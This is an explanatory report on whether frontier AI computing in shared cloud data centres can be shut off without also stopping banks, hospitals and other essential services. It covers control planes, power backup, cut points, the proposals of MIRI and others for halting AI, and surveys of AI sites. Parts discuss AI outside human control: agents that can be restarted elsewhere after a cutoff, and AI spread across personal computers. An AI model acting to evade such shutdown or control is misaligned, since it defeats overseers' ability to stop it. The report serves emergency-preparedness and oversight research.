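# Can AI Computing Be Shut Off Without Shutting Off Essential Cloud Services?

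## How a shared cloud works and where AI can be cut off

Cloud computing means renting computers over the internet. A bank that once ran its own machine room now pays a provider for servers, storage and networks. Its programs run in the provider's data centres beside those of thousands of other customers. The largest providers, chiefly Amazon, Microsoft and Google, are called hyperscale providers. They also house a large part of the world's frontier AI compute, meaning the chips, servers and sites that train or run the most capable AI models.

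Suppose an official decides that the AI on one of these providers has to stop within an hour. A bank is approving card payments on the same provider, and a hospital is reading patient records from it. Both are essential services, whose loss quickly harms the public. The official wants a selective shut-off, which stops the AI but keeps the bank and the hospital running. The risk is a joint shut-off, which stops all three. The outcome depends on how the provider has laid out its machines and where somebody intervenes.

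Deadlines this short have a precedent. In June 2026, US officials called the AI company Anthropic at 1 p.m. and gave it 90 minutes to take down two models, according to a company source in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Users had lost access to one of them, Fable, by about 10 p.m. The law professor Oren Perez recounts in *The Law of Stop* (2026) that the formal order covered only foreign nationals, but the company could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Anthropic could withdraw its own product, but a similar call to a cloud provider would concern data centers full of other customers' work.

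### Regions, zones and accounts

Cloud providers group their data centres into regions and zones. A region is a cluster of data centres in one area, and a zone is a part of the region that is designed to keep working when the rest fails. Amazon's cloud business, AWS (2024), describes a zone as one or more data centres with their own power and network connections. Its zones within a region are up to about 100 kilometres apart and do not share generators or cooling equipment. Microsoft's *What are availability zones?* describes much the same design, though some Microsoft regions have no zones.

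A cloud zone does not always have its own building. Google Cloud's *Geography and regions* calls zones and regions "logical abstractions of underlying physical resources", and in Stockholm, Mexico, Osaka and Montreal Google houses three zones in one or two data centres. Google also leases some data centres from other firms. An official who orders a zone shut off may therefore find that it shares a building with other zones, or that the person who can switch it off works for the building's owner.

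Zones exist to allow failover, the automatic transfer of work to other machines when the first ones fail. The spare machines cost money. In AWS's worked example, a customer that needs six servers pays for nine, three in each of three zones, so that losing any one zone still leaves six. Microsoft handles the transfer for some products and leaves it to the customer for others. A large bank will usually have bought this protection, but a clinic with one server in one zone has not.

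These buildings hold two broad kinds of machine. General servers, with ordinary processors, run websites, databases and payment programs. Other machines contain accelerators, which are chips for AI-type calculation, such as graphics processing units (GPUs) and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). Google Cloud notes that accelerators speed up high-performance computing as well as machine learning, so a switch that stops every accelerator would also stop work such as scientific simulations. Some sites are dedicated AI campuses, which host little or no work for other customers. Others are mixed sites, where AI and other work share buildings, power or networks.

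Everything a customer rents is tied to its account, which records its machines, its data, its bills and who may access them. An AI developer that trains models on a provider's chips has accounts there, and so does the bank. The bank can also use AI without renting accelerators, through a hosted AI model service. Its program sends text to a model that the provider runs and gets an answer back.

### The control plane

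The control plane is the software that creates, moves, permits and stops computing work, and the work itself belongs to the data plane. When a customer asks AWS for a new server, the control plane finds a physical machine with room, sets up a network connection and a disk, and issues credentials. The server can then keep running, and even restart, without the control plane. Engineers at the US bank Capital One, which runs on AWS, write in *Advice for building resilient systems in AWS* that the control plane for servers can fail or be shut off without affecting servers already running.

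The control plane is the most precise tool available to the official, because the provider can use it to shut down one customer's servers without affecting other customers'. But switching off the control plane itself doesn't stop any AI that is already running, and it leaves the provider unable to use the control plane to shut down specific servers.

Some control planes are in a different region from the work they govern. AWS runs the control plane of its identity service, which manages who may do what, in a single US region for all its ordinary commercial regions. Each region has its own working copy for checking permissions, so checks continue if the control plane fails, but nobody can change a permission until it recovers. AWS's Chinese and US government regions have separate identity systems behind what the company calls a hard boundary. Microsoft's identity and internet address lookup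 services are global and belong to no particular region, according to *Describe Azure physical infrastructure*.

### A card payment and a chatbot request

Suppose two requests reach the same cloud region at the same moment. One is a shopper's card payment, which the bank's program must approve, and the other is a student's question to a chatbot. The simplified paths below are based on Google's own list of what its services depend on.

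Each request begins with a lookup in the domain name system (DNS), which turns a name into a network address. The traffic enters the provider's network at a nearby connection point. A load balancer spreads requests over many machines and picks a server with room for each one. The payment program and the chatbot program both run on general servers. Each presents credentials to the identity service before it reads from storage, where the payment program fetches a balance and the chatbot program fetches the earlier part of the conversation.

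The two requests now take different paths. The payment program compares the balance with the price, records the debit and sends back an approval. The chatbot program passes the student's text to a group of accelerator servers, where the model generates an answer piece by piece. Both programs write to logs and send their replies over the same network. The accelerators are the only large component that the student used and the shopper did not.

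Cloud services share even more at the lower layers. Google's virtual servers and disks depend on two internal systems, Borg, which assigns work to machines, and Colossus, which stores files. These systems in turn need power and cooling, and a fault in one can disrupt the other. Google Cloud (2026) traced a July 2026 cooling failure at a Dutch site to a three-millisecond voltage drop.

Google Cloud's *Architecting disaster recovery for cloud infrastructure outages* uses real-time payments as an example of top-tier work, where customers aim for no downtime or data loss even if a whole region fails. It advises customers to design such work so that it never needs a new server or a changed permission to keep running. A bank that follows this advice can keep processing payments through many errors in an AI shutoff. The guide also says that only a very small fraction of services justify the expense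 of this protection across regions.

### From utility feed to generator

Electricity from the utility passes through transformers, switchgear, batteries and distribution units before it reaches the server racks. Consulting-Specifying Engineer's *Know the electrical, power components in a data center* lists these as the usual parts. If utility power fails, the batteries supply power until the diesel generators start. IEEE's *Data Center Power* gives a start time of 10 to 30 seconds and describes generators large enough to power the entire site.

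Google Cloud (2026) described one such chain in unusual detail after a power failure in London in October 2026. Two independent utility feeds supply the site, with duplicate paths to every critical load and a standby connection that staff switch by hand. If the voltage drops, batteries carry the load for about five minutes. In that time, a controller should detect the loss, start the generators, synchronize them and switch the site to generator power.

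When a utility disconnects a data centre at an official's request, the backup generators start if the equipment works, and they run for as long as they have fuel. To cut all power, someone has to stop the generators and either disconnect the batteries or let them drain, and this is normally done by the operator's staff. The utility feeds, generators and main switchboards serve everything in the building, so power can be cut to one group of machines only near the racks, where the circuits are smaller. Even there, the accelerators can be cut off separately only if the provider has put them on their own circuits.

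### Training and inference

Training produces a model, and inference runs the finished model to answer requests. A large training run keeps a great many accelerators working on a single job for weeks or months, so it needs them in one place, with a lot of power and fast links between them. No users are waiting on the run, and engineers save its progress at intervals, so a halt delays the developer and costs it money but doesn't affect the public that day. Inference needs far less computing at any one site. Providers run copies of a model in several places, partly to shorten the delay for users, and send requests to whichever copy has spare capacity.

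Google Cloud's *AI Zones* describes zones with large stocks of accelerators, separate from a region's ordinary zones. One is in Lincoln, Nebraska, and belongs to a region based in Council Bluffs, Iowa. Google calls these zones ideal for large-scale training. They can also serve live requests, but how well they do so depends on how much delay the application tolerates, especially if each request has to travel back to the main region.

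In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) distinguish the capacity to restrict training from the capacity to restrict inference. They point out that restricting training matters much less if the dangerous model already exists. The official in the scene would therefore need to say whether the worry is training or inference. Stopping a training run requires finding only a few very large jobs, while stopping inference requires finding every copy of the model. Unless the provider disables it, the failover that protects the bank will also move the chatbot's work to another zone.

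### Six cut points

A cut point is a level at which somebody could stop AI. The table runs from the narrowest to the widest.

| Cut point | The step | Who can act | What else would stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Withdraw a model or refuse requests to it | The developer, or the provider that hosts the model | Every product that calls the model, including any in banks and hospitals |
| Customer account | Suspend an AI developer's account | The provider, or the developer itself | The developer's websites, databases and other work under that account |
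| Accelerator servers | Shut down the machines that hold AI chips | The provider, through the control plane or at the racks | All customers' accelerator work there, scientific computing included; general servers continue |
| Building | Cut power or network to a data centre | The provider or its landlord; the fire service in an emergency | Every customer's work in the building, unless it fails over |
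| Region | Shut down all zones in one area | The provider | All work confined to the region, and changes elsewhere that need a control plane there |
| Provider | Stop the whole company's cloud | The provider's management | Every customer everywhere |

Outsiders sometimes act directly at the building level. Google Cloud (2023) reports that the fire marshal ordered the power off during a fire in Paris in 2023. In most other rows of the table, a government would have to work through the company. A bill before the US Congress would give the US government explicit power to order some of the narrower steps.

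Perez gives a different list of six sites, based on the parts of an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks by operating other software. They are the model, the agent's connections to its tools, the server that runs the agent's program, the servers that run the model, the chips in those servers and the power supply. The agent's program and the model usually run on different firms' servers, so a cutoff at one provider can leave part of the activity running at another. Instructions the model has already issued may still take effect after it is stopped, and somebody can restart the agent's program elsewhere if its server is shut down. None of these cutoffs can reverse a payment the agent has already made.

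### Three kinds of overlap

AI and essential services may share a cloud in any of three ways, and the official's chances of shutting off only the AI differ in each.

The loosest form of sharing is a common provider. A bank and an AI developer might both pay Amazon, for example, but use machines in different states with different power supplies. Only action against Amazon as a whole would disrupt both, and an official wouldn't need to go that far to cut off the developer.

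Sharing a site or control plane links the bank and the AI developer more closely. If the bank's servers are in the same building as the accelerators, cutting the building's power shuts down both, except for any services that can fail over to another site. Even if they are far apart, they may depend on the same identity service. Whether the bank is affected depends on how the provider cuts off the AI developer. The provider might be able to disable the developer's account alone in seconds, while a less selective step at the same site would also affect the bank.

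In the last kind, an essential service itself calls an AI model, as when a bank's fraud check or a hospital's note-taking program sends each case to a hosted AI model. Rearranging buildings or circuits does not help, because the AI is part of the service. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) accepts that operators can disconnect a model on known infrastructure, but counts support for essential services among the things that make shutdown harder. If the official stops only the model, the hospital's records stay online, but the program that summarises them stops working. The amount of harm depends on whether staff can still work from the records themselves.

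## Arguments about switching off AI on its own

Writers on AI emergencies disagree on whether an official could shut off AI without disrupting services such as banks and hospitals. Some treat AI as machinery in known buildings, which operators can switch off. Others treat it as part of the services themselves, so switching it off would harm the public wherever the machines are. A few say the answer depends on how companies and governments arrange their computing, which they could change. All three groups argue mainly from how computing systems and institutions work, and rarely from tests of an actual shut-off.

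### AI as machinery in known buildings

Barnett and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit that wants governments to be able to halt AI development, state this view most plainly. They call it "relatively technically straightforward" to shut down AI that is contained to data centres. They do not explain why, but *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) gives most of the reasoning. Training requires specialised chips in large enough numbers to be detected, the chips are easy to count, and the supply chain that makes them is concentrated. An authority that knows where the chips are can send someone to turn them off, and a stored copy of the model cannot run until somebody finds other chips for it.

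Barnett and colleagues also grade the tools by how ready they are. They see no technological hurdle to inspecting sites regularly or to restricting AI at the data centre, for instance with kill switches for chips. They give their lowest grade to software restrictions, which they think may be easier to subvert. A provider can nonetheless stop a single customer's servers with software, through the control plane. The grade is probably low because MIRI's plans have to work against a developer or government that is hiding its work, whereas the official is dealing with a provider that has agreed to help.

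Barnett and Scher use the term "Off Switch" for the technical, legal and institutional means by which a legitimate authority could halt all dangerous AI development and use worldwide, for decades if necessary. They want it to have levels that differ in how long the halt lasts and which kinds of AI it covers, so that an authority could limit its response to a narrow threat. They also ask whether there are several independent ways to shut off any given data centre, since backup generators can keep one running after its grid power is cut.

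Barnett and Scher's agenda consists mostly of open questions, about 400 in all. They point out that AI computing may be located beside other computing or inside sensitive military facilities, and they ask how governments could discourage this. They are concerned that foreign inspectors would struggle to monitor such places. They don't discuss services like the hospital's records, but keeping AI computing separate would help the hospital too.

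This argument applies only to AI in data centres. If an AI system had spread across large numbers of personal computers, Barnett and colleagues say it is unclear whether anyone could shut it down. The measures they list for further research include switching off parts of the electrical grid and using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics over a wide area. Either would shut off AI and essential services together on an enormous scale. Acting early, while the AI is still in buildings that operators control, would therefore help protect essential services. Barnett and colleagues also propose circuit breakers, or fail-safe mechanisms, in the stock market, the power grid and supply chains to guard against failures that AI causes. Some of these might also limit the damage from a clumsy shutdown.

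This argument is strong for a dedicated AI campus, because the operator controls the equipment and shutting it down would stop little else. How much of the world's AI it covers depends on the share that runs on such campuses. The argument is weaker for a site that mixes AI with other computing, because "straightforward" describes turning the machines off, and neither paper tries to show that the other work would keep running.

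### AI as part of the services

Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), law scholars at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* that it may be impossible to shut down a dangerous AI without disrupting civilisation if AI has become part of power grids, communication networks and the global financial system.

Their larger aim is to show that international law obliges states to guard against catastrophic AI risks even when nobody knows how likely those risks are. That argument requires only that an off switch might be unavailable, and they grant that people may be able to disable a runaway system.

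*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* sets out three conditions for a simple shutdown: people must recognise the danger in time, trace it to components they can reach, and be able to interrupt it without creating a greater hazard. All three can hold, particularly when a system has clear boundaries and its operators have tested their procedures. The third may fail if the shutdown would also cut off essential services.

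Suppose a bank moves its fraud checks to a hosted AI model and, over a few years, lets its fraud analysts go and retires its older software. An official can still order the model shut off, and the provider can still do it in minutes. But the bank would then have to either let payments through unchecked or refuse them, and everyone involved knows this in advance. According to the paper, an organisation can keep its legal authority and its physical access to the machines and still find it increasingly hard to intervene, because it no longer has a workable alternative.

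The harm may then pass between sectors. Electricity supports communications, and communications support logistics, banking and emergency response. A communications failure can slow the coordination of repairs, which prolongs the failure. The paper cites modelling work from 2010 in which failures cascade between networks that depend on each other, but warns that such models do not establish what real infrastructure would do.

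It gathers the conditions for effective intervention into one expression:

*C* = *f*(*L*, *O*, *A*, *I*, *D*, *B*)

Here *C* is the capacity to intervene. *L* is the ability to locate the dangerous process, *O* the ability to observe what it does, *A* the authority to act and *I* the ability to isolate or interrupt the right components. *D* is how much important functions depend on the system, and *B* is the independent fallback capacity those functions have. The paper does not specify units or the function's form, so nobody can calculate *C* from it. The expression still helps show how a government could be strong on location, authority and isolation yet unable to act because dependence is high and there is no fallback.

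Spare capacity can also keep the dangerous system running, as failover would. The fallback has to be independent of whatever the official is shutting off. If a backup fraud check calls the same model as the first, both will fail when that model is shut off.

California's legislators addressed the problem in SB 1047, a bill the governor vetoed in 2024. Druzin and colleagues note that it would have required developers to be able to shut a model down fully. When doing so, developers would have had to consider, as appropriate, the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure.

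The case is weakest in its evidence. Both works discuss the possible effects of dependence, but neither is designed to measure how much any particular bank, grid or hospital depends on AI today. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* also acknowledges that the dependence is reversible. Independent fallback systems, staff who keep their skills and rehearsed procedures for switching over would make an interruption less harmful.

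### Separation as a design choice

If preparation can reduce the disruption, then whether AI can be shut off alone depends partly on what people build beforehand. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) contains the most detailed engineering proposals. Aaron Scher also co-wrote both MIRI works above, so this paper is more an attempt to fill in what they leave open than a competing view.

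Scher and Thiergart consider a treaty, such as one in which the United States and China agree to stop large training runs but do not trust each other. An operator could prove that its chips are not training anything by showing that they have no power. Scher and Thiergart call this emergency chip shutdown and describe two ways to do it.

An operator can disconnect a whole data centre from its main and backup power supplies. Outsiders can check this without going in by measuring the site's power draw, accounting for any on-site generators and perhaps looking for heat with thermal cameras. Scher and Thiergart rate the option as highly feasible within a year.

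The operator can also unplug only certain AI chips or servers and leave the rest of the site running. The building then still draws power and gives off heat, so readings from outside are much weaker evidence that the chips are off. Scher and Thiergart suggest using cameras or physical inspections instead. It might also help if AI chips and other chips differ greatly in what they need from outside, such as power.

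Unplugging a whole site harms everyone else who has important work there, "hence the importance of avoiding co-location". This is their main reason for wanting AI and other computing in separate places. A further reason is that mixed sites make it harder to check for undeclared chips. An inspector can work out how much power the declared chips should use and compare that with what the site draws, but the comparison becomes difficult when AI and other chips share the supply. By their figures, 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 accelerators draw about 130 megawatts, so a thousand left running would add only 1.3 megawatts, which ordinary variation in other customers' work could hide. The same 1.3 megawatts would be conspicuous on a site that is supposed to be switched off.

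Scher and Thiergart would also gather AI chips into fewer places, so that fewer sites need guarding and inspection. This need not change who owns the chips or who may use them, since cloud customers already use machines they never see. A bank could keep its databases in an ordinary data centre and send its AI requests to a campus hundreds of kilometres away. If the campus were shut down, the databases would keep running, but the AI requests would fail and the bank would still be relying on the model.

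They are aware of this. They regard cutting power to AI chips as a measure for emergencies and transitions, because AI may be creating a great deal of economic value or contributing to critical services. They therefore spend much of their report looking for ways to stop some AI work and allow the rest, and two of these are relevant to a selective shut-off.

One proposal is to limit the links between chips. The fast links in a large training run carry constant corrections to the model, whereas a text request sends only words in and out. An operator could therefore divide the chips into groups of, say, 128, with fast links inside each group and very slow ones between groups. The groups could still answer a hospital's text requests but could not work together efficiently on a large training run. Scher and Thiergart think operators could do this within a year using modified network equipment,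 and that cameras and inspections could confirm it without anyone reading the operators' or users' code. The limits would hamper work with images and video, and better methods of training over slow links might defeat them. They also would not help if the danger lies in the model's answers.

The other is an operating licence for each chip. A software update would let an accelerator run only for a set time or amount of computing, after which a regulator would have to renew its licence. Since the licence can include the chip's identity, a regulator could in principle renew the hospital's chips and refuse the developer's, without affecting general servers. Scher and Thiergart estimate that this is one to three years away and doubt that it would withstand a determined state. Shutdown would also be slow unless the licences were short, because each chip could keep running until its licence ran out.

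Other writers also look for steps short of a general shutdown. Gruetzemacher (2026), of the Transformative Futures Institute, proposes graded responses to AI outside human control, from isolating a particular system to denying it computing power and shutting down networks. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, propose judging before deployment whether a use is high-stakes, as in critical infrastructure, and whether its failure could cascade. A hospital that did this before adopting an AI model could require a manual alternative from the start.

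Scher and Thiergart roughly estimate when each mechanism could be ready, but their estimates give little indication of what it would take to rearrange an existing cloud. Barnett and colleagues rate consolidating AI chips into declared data centres as needing significant effort. Putting the next AI campus on its own site is far easier than moving accelerators out of buildings where banks already have servers.

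### Premises and possible counter-evidence

The papers state some of the premises below. The rest are implicit, but the argument cannot settle the official's case without them.

| Argument | Premise | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| AI is machinery that operators can switch off | Authorities can find the chips that run the AI | Large stocks of accelerators that nobody can quickly locate, or copies of the model on personal computers |
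| | Staff can stop those chips reliably | A site where staff tried to stop the machines and some kept running |
| | Little else shares the same power, building or controls | Essential services that failed when an operator cut off AI machines |
| AI is part of essential services | The services cannot work without it | Banks or hospitals that carried on through the loss of an AI model |
| | They have no independent fallback | A drill in which staff or older software took over in time |
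| | The harm spreads between sectors | AI outages whose effects stayed within a few organisations |
| | The dangerous AI is the same AI that the services use | An inventory showing that the services use other models, which the official could leave running |
| Separation is a design choice | Essential services do not need accelerators close by | Services that fail or slow down badly when the AI they call is far away |
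| | Separate sites also have separate controls | A software fault that stopped both an AI site and ordinary servers elsewhere |
| | Somebody does the work before the emergency | New sites that still put AI and other work on the same circuits |

These premises need different kinds of evidence. A site survey can show how often AI and other work share a building, and a power outage can show whether the other work keeps running. Finding out whether a hospital can manage without its AI model requires observing a hospital that has lost it.

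### Where the arguments miss each other

Barnett and colleagues at MIRI call a shutdown straightforward, while the law scholars Druzin and colleagues say it may be impossible. Both could be right about the same system, because Barnett and colleagues are describing what operators can do to machines, and Druzin and colleagues are describing what the public could bear afterwards. In the expression above, the MIRI argument rests on *L* and *I*, the ability to locate and isolate, and the legal argument rests on *D*, dependence. Evidence that a provider can switch off its accelerators in five minutes would therefore not weaken the legal argument.

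The arguments may also concern different kinds of AI. MIRI targets frontier AI. A grid operator might forecast demand with a small model on its own servers, and an order against frontier systems could leave that model running. The fear that a shutdown would cause enormous harm applies fully only where the dangerous system and the useful one are the same model, or where they share machines that the operator cannot divide. Hosted AI model services make this overlap more likely, because many customers use the same few models.

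The disruption also depends on how long the AI stays off. The official in the earlier example wants a stop within the hour, and it might last a day. Barnett and Scher have in mind a halt of years or decades. Hospital staff can probably write their own notes for a day. Over a month the extra work might become serious, but over several years the hospital could hire more staff and buy other software. Any claim that the disruption would be unbearable therefore needs to specify a duration, and the worst period may be the early weeks, before anyone has had time to adapt.

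### Deciding to act

All of these arguments assume that somebody has already decided to act. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) is a RAND report on cases in which human oversight fails to constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI. It finds no clear threshold at which such an incident should trigger an emergency response, and it warns that the risks grow as AI becomes embedded in essential services. It recommends that developers set rules for raising the alarm and rehearse them regularly, and that containment measures be rapid and flexible.

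*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a RAND exercise in which participants acted as the senior committee of the US National Security Council and recommended a response to an AI crisis. Their priorities included resilient infrastructure and a response plan made before the crisis. Such an exercise records what participants found they lacked, but it cannot show that a plan would have worked.

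Barnett and Scher ask what balance an authority should strike between false alarms and missed dangers. The answer depends partly on what else a shut-off would stop. On expected harm alone, a shut-off is worthwhile when the probability that the danger is real is greater than the harm the shut-off would do divided by the harm it would prevent if the danger were real. If cutting the power would also take down a hospital's records and a bank's payments, and this made the shut-off ten times as harmful, the threshold probability would also rise tenfold. An official who would switch off a dedicated campus on a 2 per cent chance of catastrophe would wait for a 20 per cent chance at the mixed site.

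## Registers and site surveys of shared use

An official who wants to shut off only a cloud provider's AI computing needs to know which essential services depend on that provider and whether they run in the same buildings as the AI chips. Financial regulators have collected good evidence on dependence. Much of the public evidence on location comes from Epoch AI, a research group that works largely from satellite images and building permits. Neither set of records shows which buildings hold both a bank's servers and an AI developer's chips.

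### Suppliers that banks have in common

Under the European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which began to apply in January 2025, banks and other financial firms keep registers of their contracts for IT services. The EU's three financial supervisors collected the registers and used them in deciding which suppliers were critical, according to *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025), a notice from the securities supervisor, ESMA. The resulting list of 19 companies includes Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft, as Reuters reported in *Amazon, Google named by EU among 'critical' tech providers for finance industry* (2025). It also includes telecoms companies, specialist financial technology firms and data centre operators, according to the law firm TLT's *EU regulators designate critical ICT third-party providers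 under DORA*. Cloud providers lease some of their buildings from data centre operators, so a bank may depend on an operator it has never dealt with.

The United Kingdom has singled out the same large cloud companies. Its Treasury designates some suppliers to financial firms as "critical third parties". The FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026) explains that so many firms rely on these suppliers' services that one failure could affect several firms or markets at the same time. The UK government's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers* lists the first four, designated with effect from 13 July 2026, as regional companies belonging to Microsoft, Google Cloud, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. The Bank of England and two other regulators can now gather information from them, assess their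 resilience and make rules for them.

The Treasury added five more suppliers in November 2026: BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3 (Wraight, 2026, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*). These companies mainly sell financial software, data and payment services. BlackRock's Aladdin platform, for instance, provides investment management technology to other institutions. Form3, which handles payments, runs on several clouds at once. A bank that uses Form3 therefore depends on those clouds indirectly, although using several should let payments continue if one stops.

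The older American evidence includes the US Treasury's 2023 *Treasury Cloud Report*, which found that some smaller and mid-sized institutions ran their IT entirely in the cloud. Others had come to depend on the cloud indirectly, because their software suppliers were moving away from products that run on a customer's premises. Finextra's *US Treasury launches cloud services steering committee* reports that the Treasury found the market centred on Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so an incident at one could affect many financial clients at once. The Treasury thought that this concentration "likely exists" across banking, securities and insurance, but that regulators had to close large gaps in their data before they could assess it. The EU's registers of contracts are meant to supply that kind of data.

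The European Central Bank (ECB) returned to the subject in November 2026. EconoTimes' *ECB Warns Cyber Incidents at Tech Providers Could Hit Euro Area Banks* reports that a few large providers outside the EU handle much of the IT that euro area banks outsource, and that an incident at one could affect large parts of the banking system. About one in five cyber incidents affecting these banks began with an outside supplier. *Third parties cause third of ICT failures, Dora report shows* (Walker, 2026) reports that third parties caused a third of IT failures across EU finance. The two figures cover different groups of firms and different kinds of event, so they need not conflict.

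No cyber incident has yet become systemic among euro area banks, and the ECB found that most major incidents had limited impact. This offers some reassurance about briefly losing a supplier, but little about an order to close a whole provider, which would remove far more at once. In a November 2025 speech, the ECB warned that banks outsource some critical functions that are difficult or impossible to replace. A year later, the EU's supervisors still counted external dependencies among the financial system's key vulnerabilities (European Banking Authority, *ESAs call for vigilance over external dependencies, cyber threats and private credit*, 2026).

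### From companies to buildings

All of this evidence is about companies. The UK's designation of "Amazon Web Services EMEA SARL" shows that British finance relies on Amazon, but not which data centres the banks use or what else is in them. British oversight also covers only the systemic services that a provider sells to finance, not the AI it hosts for a developer.

Both regimes cover only finance. A hospital that keeps patient records on Amazon's cloud does not report the contract under either, and neither does a delivery firm or a benefits office. An official could easily know that a provider is critical to banks but have no list of the hospitals that use it. Government work is sometimes easier to locate, since Amazon runs separate regions for the US government.

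The companies on the regulators' lists also own most of the world's AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts Meta's share at roughly a tenth of the world total, so the other four, which the UK designated in July 2026, owned about 60 per cent. AI and banking therefore overlap heavily at the company level, and whether the official can issue a narrower order depends on what is at each site.

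### The largest AI sites

Epoch AI treats one or more neighbouring buildings as a single AI data centre if they run AI chips and have a common operator or hardware owner. As a rule of thumb, it counts buildings less than 10 kilometres apart as neighbouring. A single "data centre" may therefore be a campus of many buildings, which may or may not be on one network.

Epoch AI covers 99 such sites, with a combined IT power capacity of 15.7 gigawatts (GW). IT power is what the servers, storage and network equipment can draw. With cooling and other overheads, the total is 20.4 GW, compared with New York City's peak demand of 11 GW. Actual consumption is typically 60 to 80 per cent of capacity. The table lists the five largest sites by IT power, with computing given in H100 equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would match a site's peak speed.

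| Site | Owner of the chips | AI users | IT power (MW) | H100 equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Memphis | SpaceXAI | SpaceXAI, Cursor, Anthropic | 1,246 | 1,475,000 |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon | Anthropic | 1,037 | 818,000 |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | Oracle | OpenAI | 824 | 1,019,000 |
| Prometheus, Ohio | Meta | Meta | 676 | 770,000 |
| Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | OpenAI, Microsoft | 636 | 769,000 |

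These five sites have 28 per cent of the IT power in the survey. Amazon, Oracle and Microsoft, which own the chips at three of them, are critical suppliers to British finance. But if New Carlisle runs only Anthropic's work, closing it would not affect the British banks that use Amazon.

Epoch AI found that the amount of computing at the largest site had doubled about every seven months since August 2024. Colossus 1 was the largest site in the survey when it reached 100,000 H100 equivalents in September 2024. Colossus 2 now has almost fifteen times that capacity. If companies put a larger share of the world's AI computing on sites like these, an official could stop more of it by closing a few of them.

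### Counting chips from the air

The survey's reliability depends on how Epoch AI estimates the number of chips from a photograph, which its *Methodology* explains. Researchers first find a site through news reports, company announcements, databases or satellite images. They look for cooling equipment outside the buildings, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation, which together distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse. Permits often list the number and size of the generators, and sometimes the owner and the planned number of buildings.

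The researchers then estimate how much heat the cooling equipment can remove. At a Google building in Omaha they counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, and their model gave a capacity of 210.5 MW. A permit for the building listed a water flow that converts to almost the same figure. From the cooling capacity they work out the IT power, and unless a company has disclosed its chips, they infer the likely type from what the owner was buying at the time. The number of chips follows:

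*chips* = *IT power* ÷ (*power per chip* × *overheads*)

The overheads allow for processors, memory and networking in the AI servers and a modest amount of other IT equipment, but not for a hall of ordinary servers. If a building held a bank's databases as well as accelerators, the formula would count the databases' heat as coming from additional AI chips. The method may therefore overstate the number of AI chips at a mixed site, which can make the site look more like an AI campus than it is. This problem does not arise where a company has disclosed its chip numbers.

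The method estimates power fairly well. Where Epoch AI had another figure for comparison, its cooling model's estimate was between 77 and 118 per cent of that figure. Some of this agreement comes from tuning the model to those figures. For Stargate Abilene, figures from six sources ranged from 139 to 190 MW per building, and the researchers settled on 147 MW. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, they first mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and got 1.5 GW, which is unrealistic for a building of that size.

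The survey is weaker on who uses each site. Its records have a field for AI users, which Epoch AI had filled in for 71 of 96 sites in one version of the data. Cloud companies often keep secret which AI developer rents which site, and how much of it. The records have no field for other customers, so a hospital's servers could be at any of the 96 sites without appearing in the survey.

Some AI data centres are hard to identify from outside. The standard AWS data centre has no obvious cooling fans outside, yet it can hold tens of thousands of Amazon's Trainium AI chips. This makes the survey less useful for finding shared use, because these buildings are likely to house AI beside other customers' work. Sites under 100 MW are also easy to miss, and there are many of them.

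Epoch AI estimates that its survey covers 46 per cent of the world's working AI computing as of 3 December 2026, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 30 to 79 per cent. It prioritises the largest sites and, with some exceptions, includes only those that began operating in 2024 or later, to focus on facilities designed for AI. The survey would usually exclude an older cloud building with a few added rows of accelerators. Both choices favour dedicated campuses, so the unsurveyed part probably contains a larger proportion of mixed sites.

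### How much AI is on dedicated campuses

The survey has no field that separates dedicated from mixed sites, but the names of the users can help tell them apart. OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceXAI do not run a general-purpose cloud for customers such as banks, so a site where only companies like these use the AI chips is a good candidate for a dedicated campus. Google, Microsoft and Alibaba sell general cloud services, and Meta runs its social networks, so AI at their sites is more likely to share space with other work.

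The table applies this test to the sites that Epoch AI listed in June 2026. By the end of May, 37 of them had chips running, equivalent to about 7.3 million H100s in total. The sorting and totals are rough calculations from the list, not Epoch AI's findings.

| AI users named for the site | Sites | H100 equivalents | Share | Likely kind of site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only AI developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceXAI | 8 | 2.7 million | 37% | Mostly dedicated |
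| Google, Meta, Microsoft or Alibaba, alone or with others | 20 | 3.8 million | 52% | Some dedicated, some mixed |
| None named | 9 | 0.8 million | 11% | Unknown |

The 37 per cent is the part most likely to be on dedicated campuses. The evidence for this is weak at three of the eight sites, because Amazon owns them and could place other customers' servers there. Colossus 1 is the clearest example of a dedicated site, because Anthropic rents the entire data centre.

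Microsoft's two Fairwater sites and Meta's Prometheus, from the table's largest group, probably belong with the campuses too, because they are very large and concentrate on AI. Adding them brings the dedicated share to about 59 per cent of the computing in the list.

Google accounts for a further 22 per cent, across 13 sites, and is the hardest to classify. One site is in Lincoln, where Google has an AI zone, and another is in Council Bluffs, where its ordinary cloud region is based. Accelerators there might be in their own buildings or in the same building as a customer's databases. The survey can't show which, so the official would have to ask Google.

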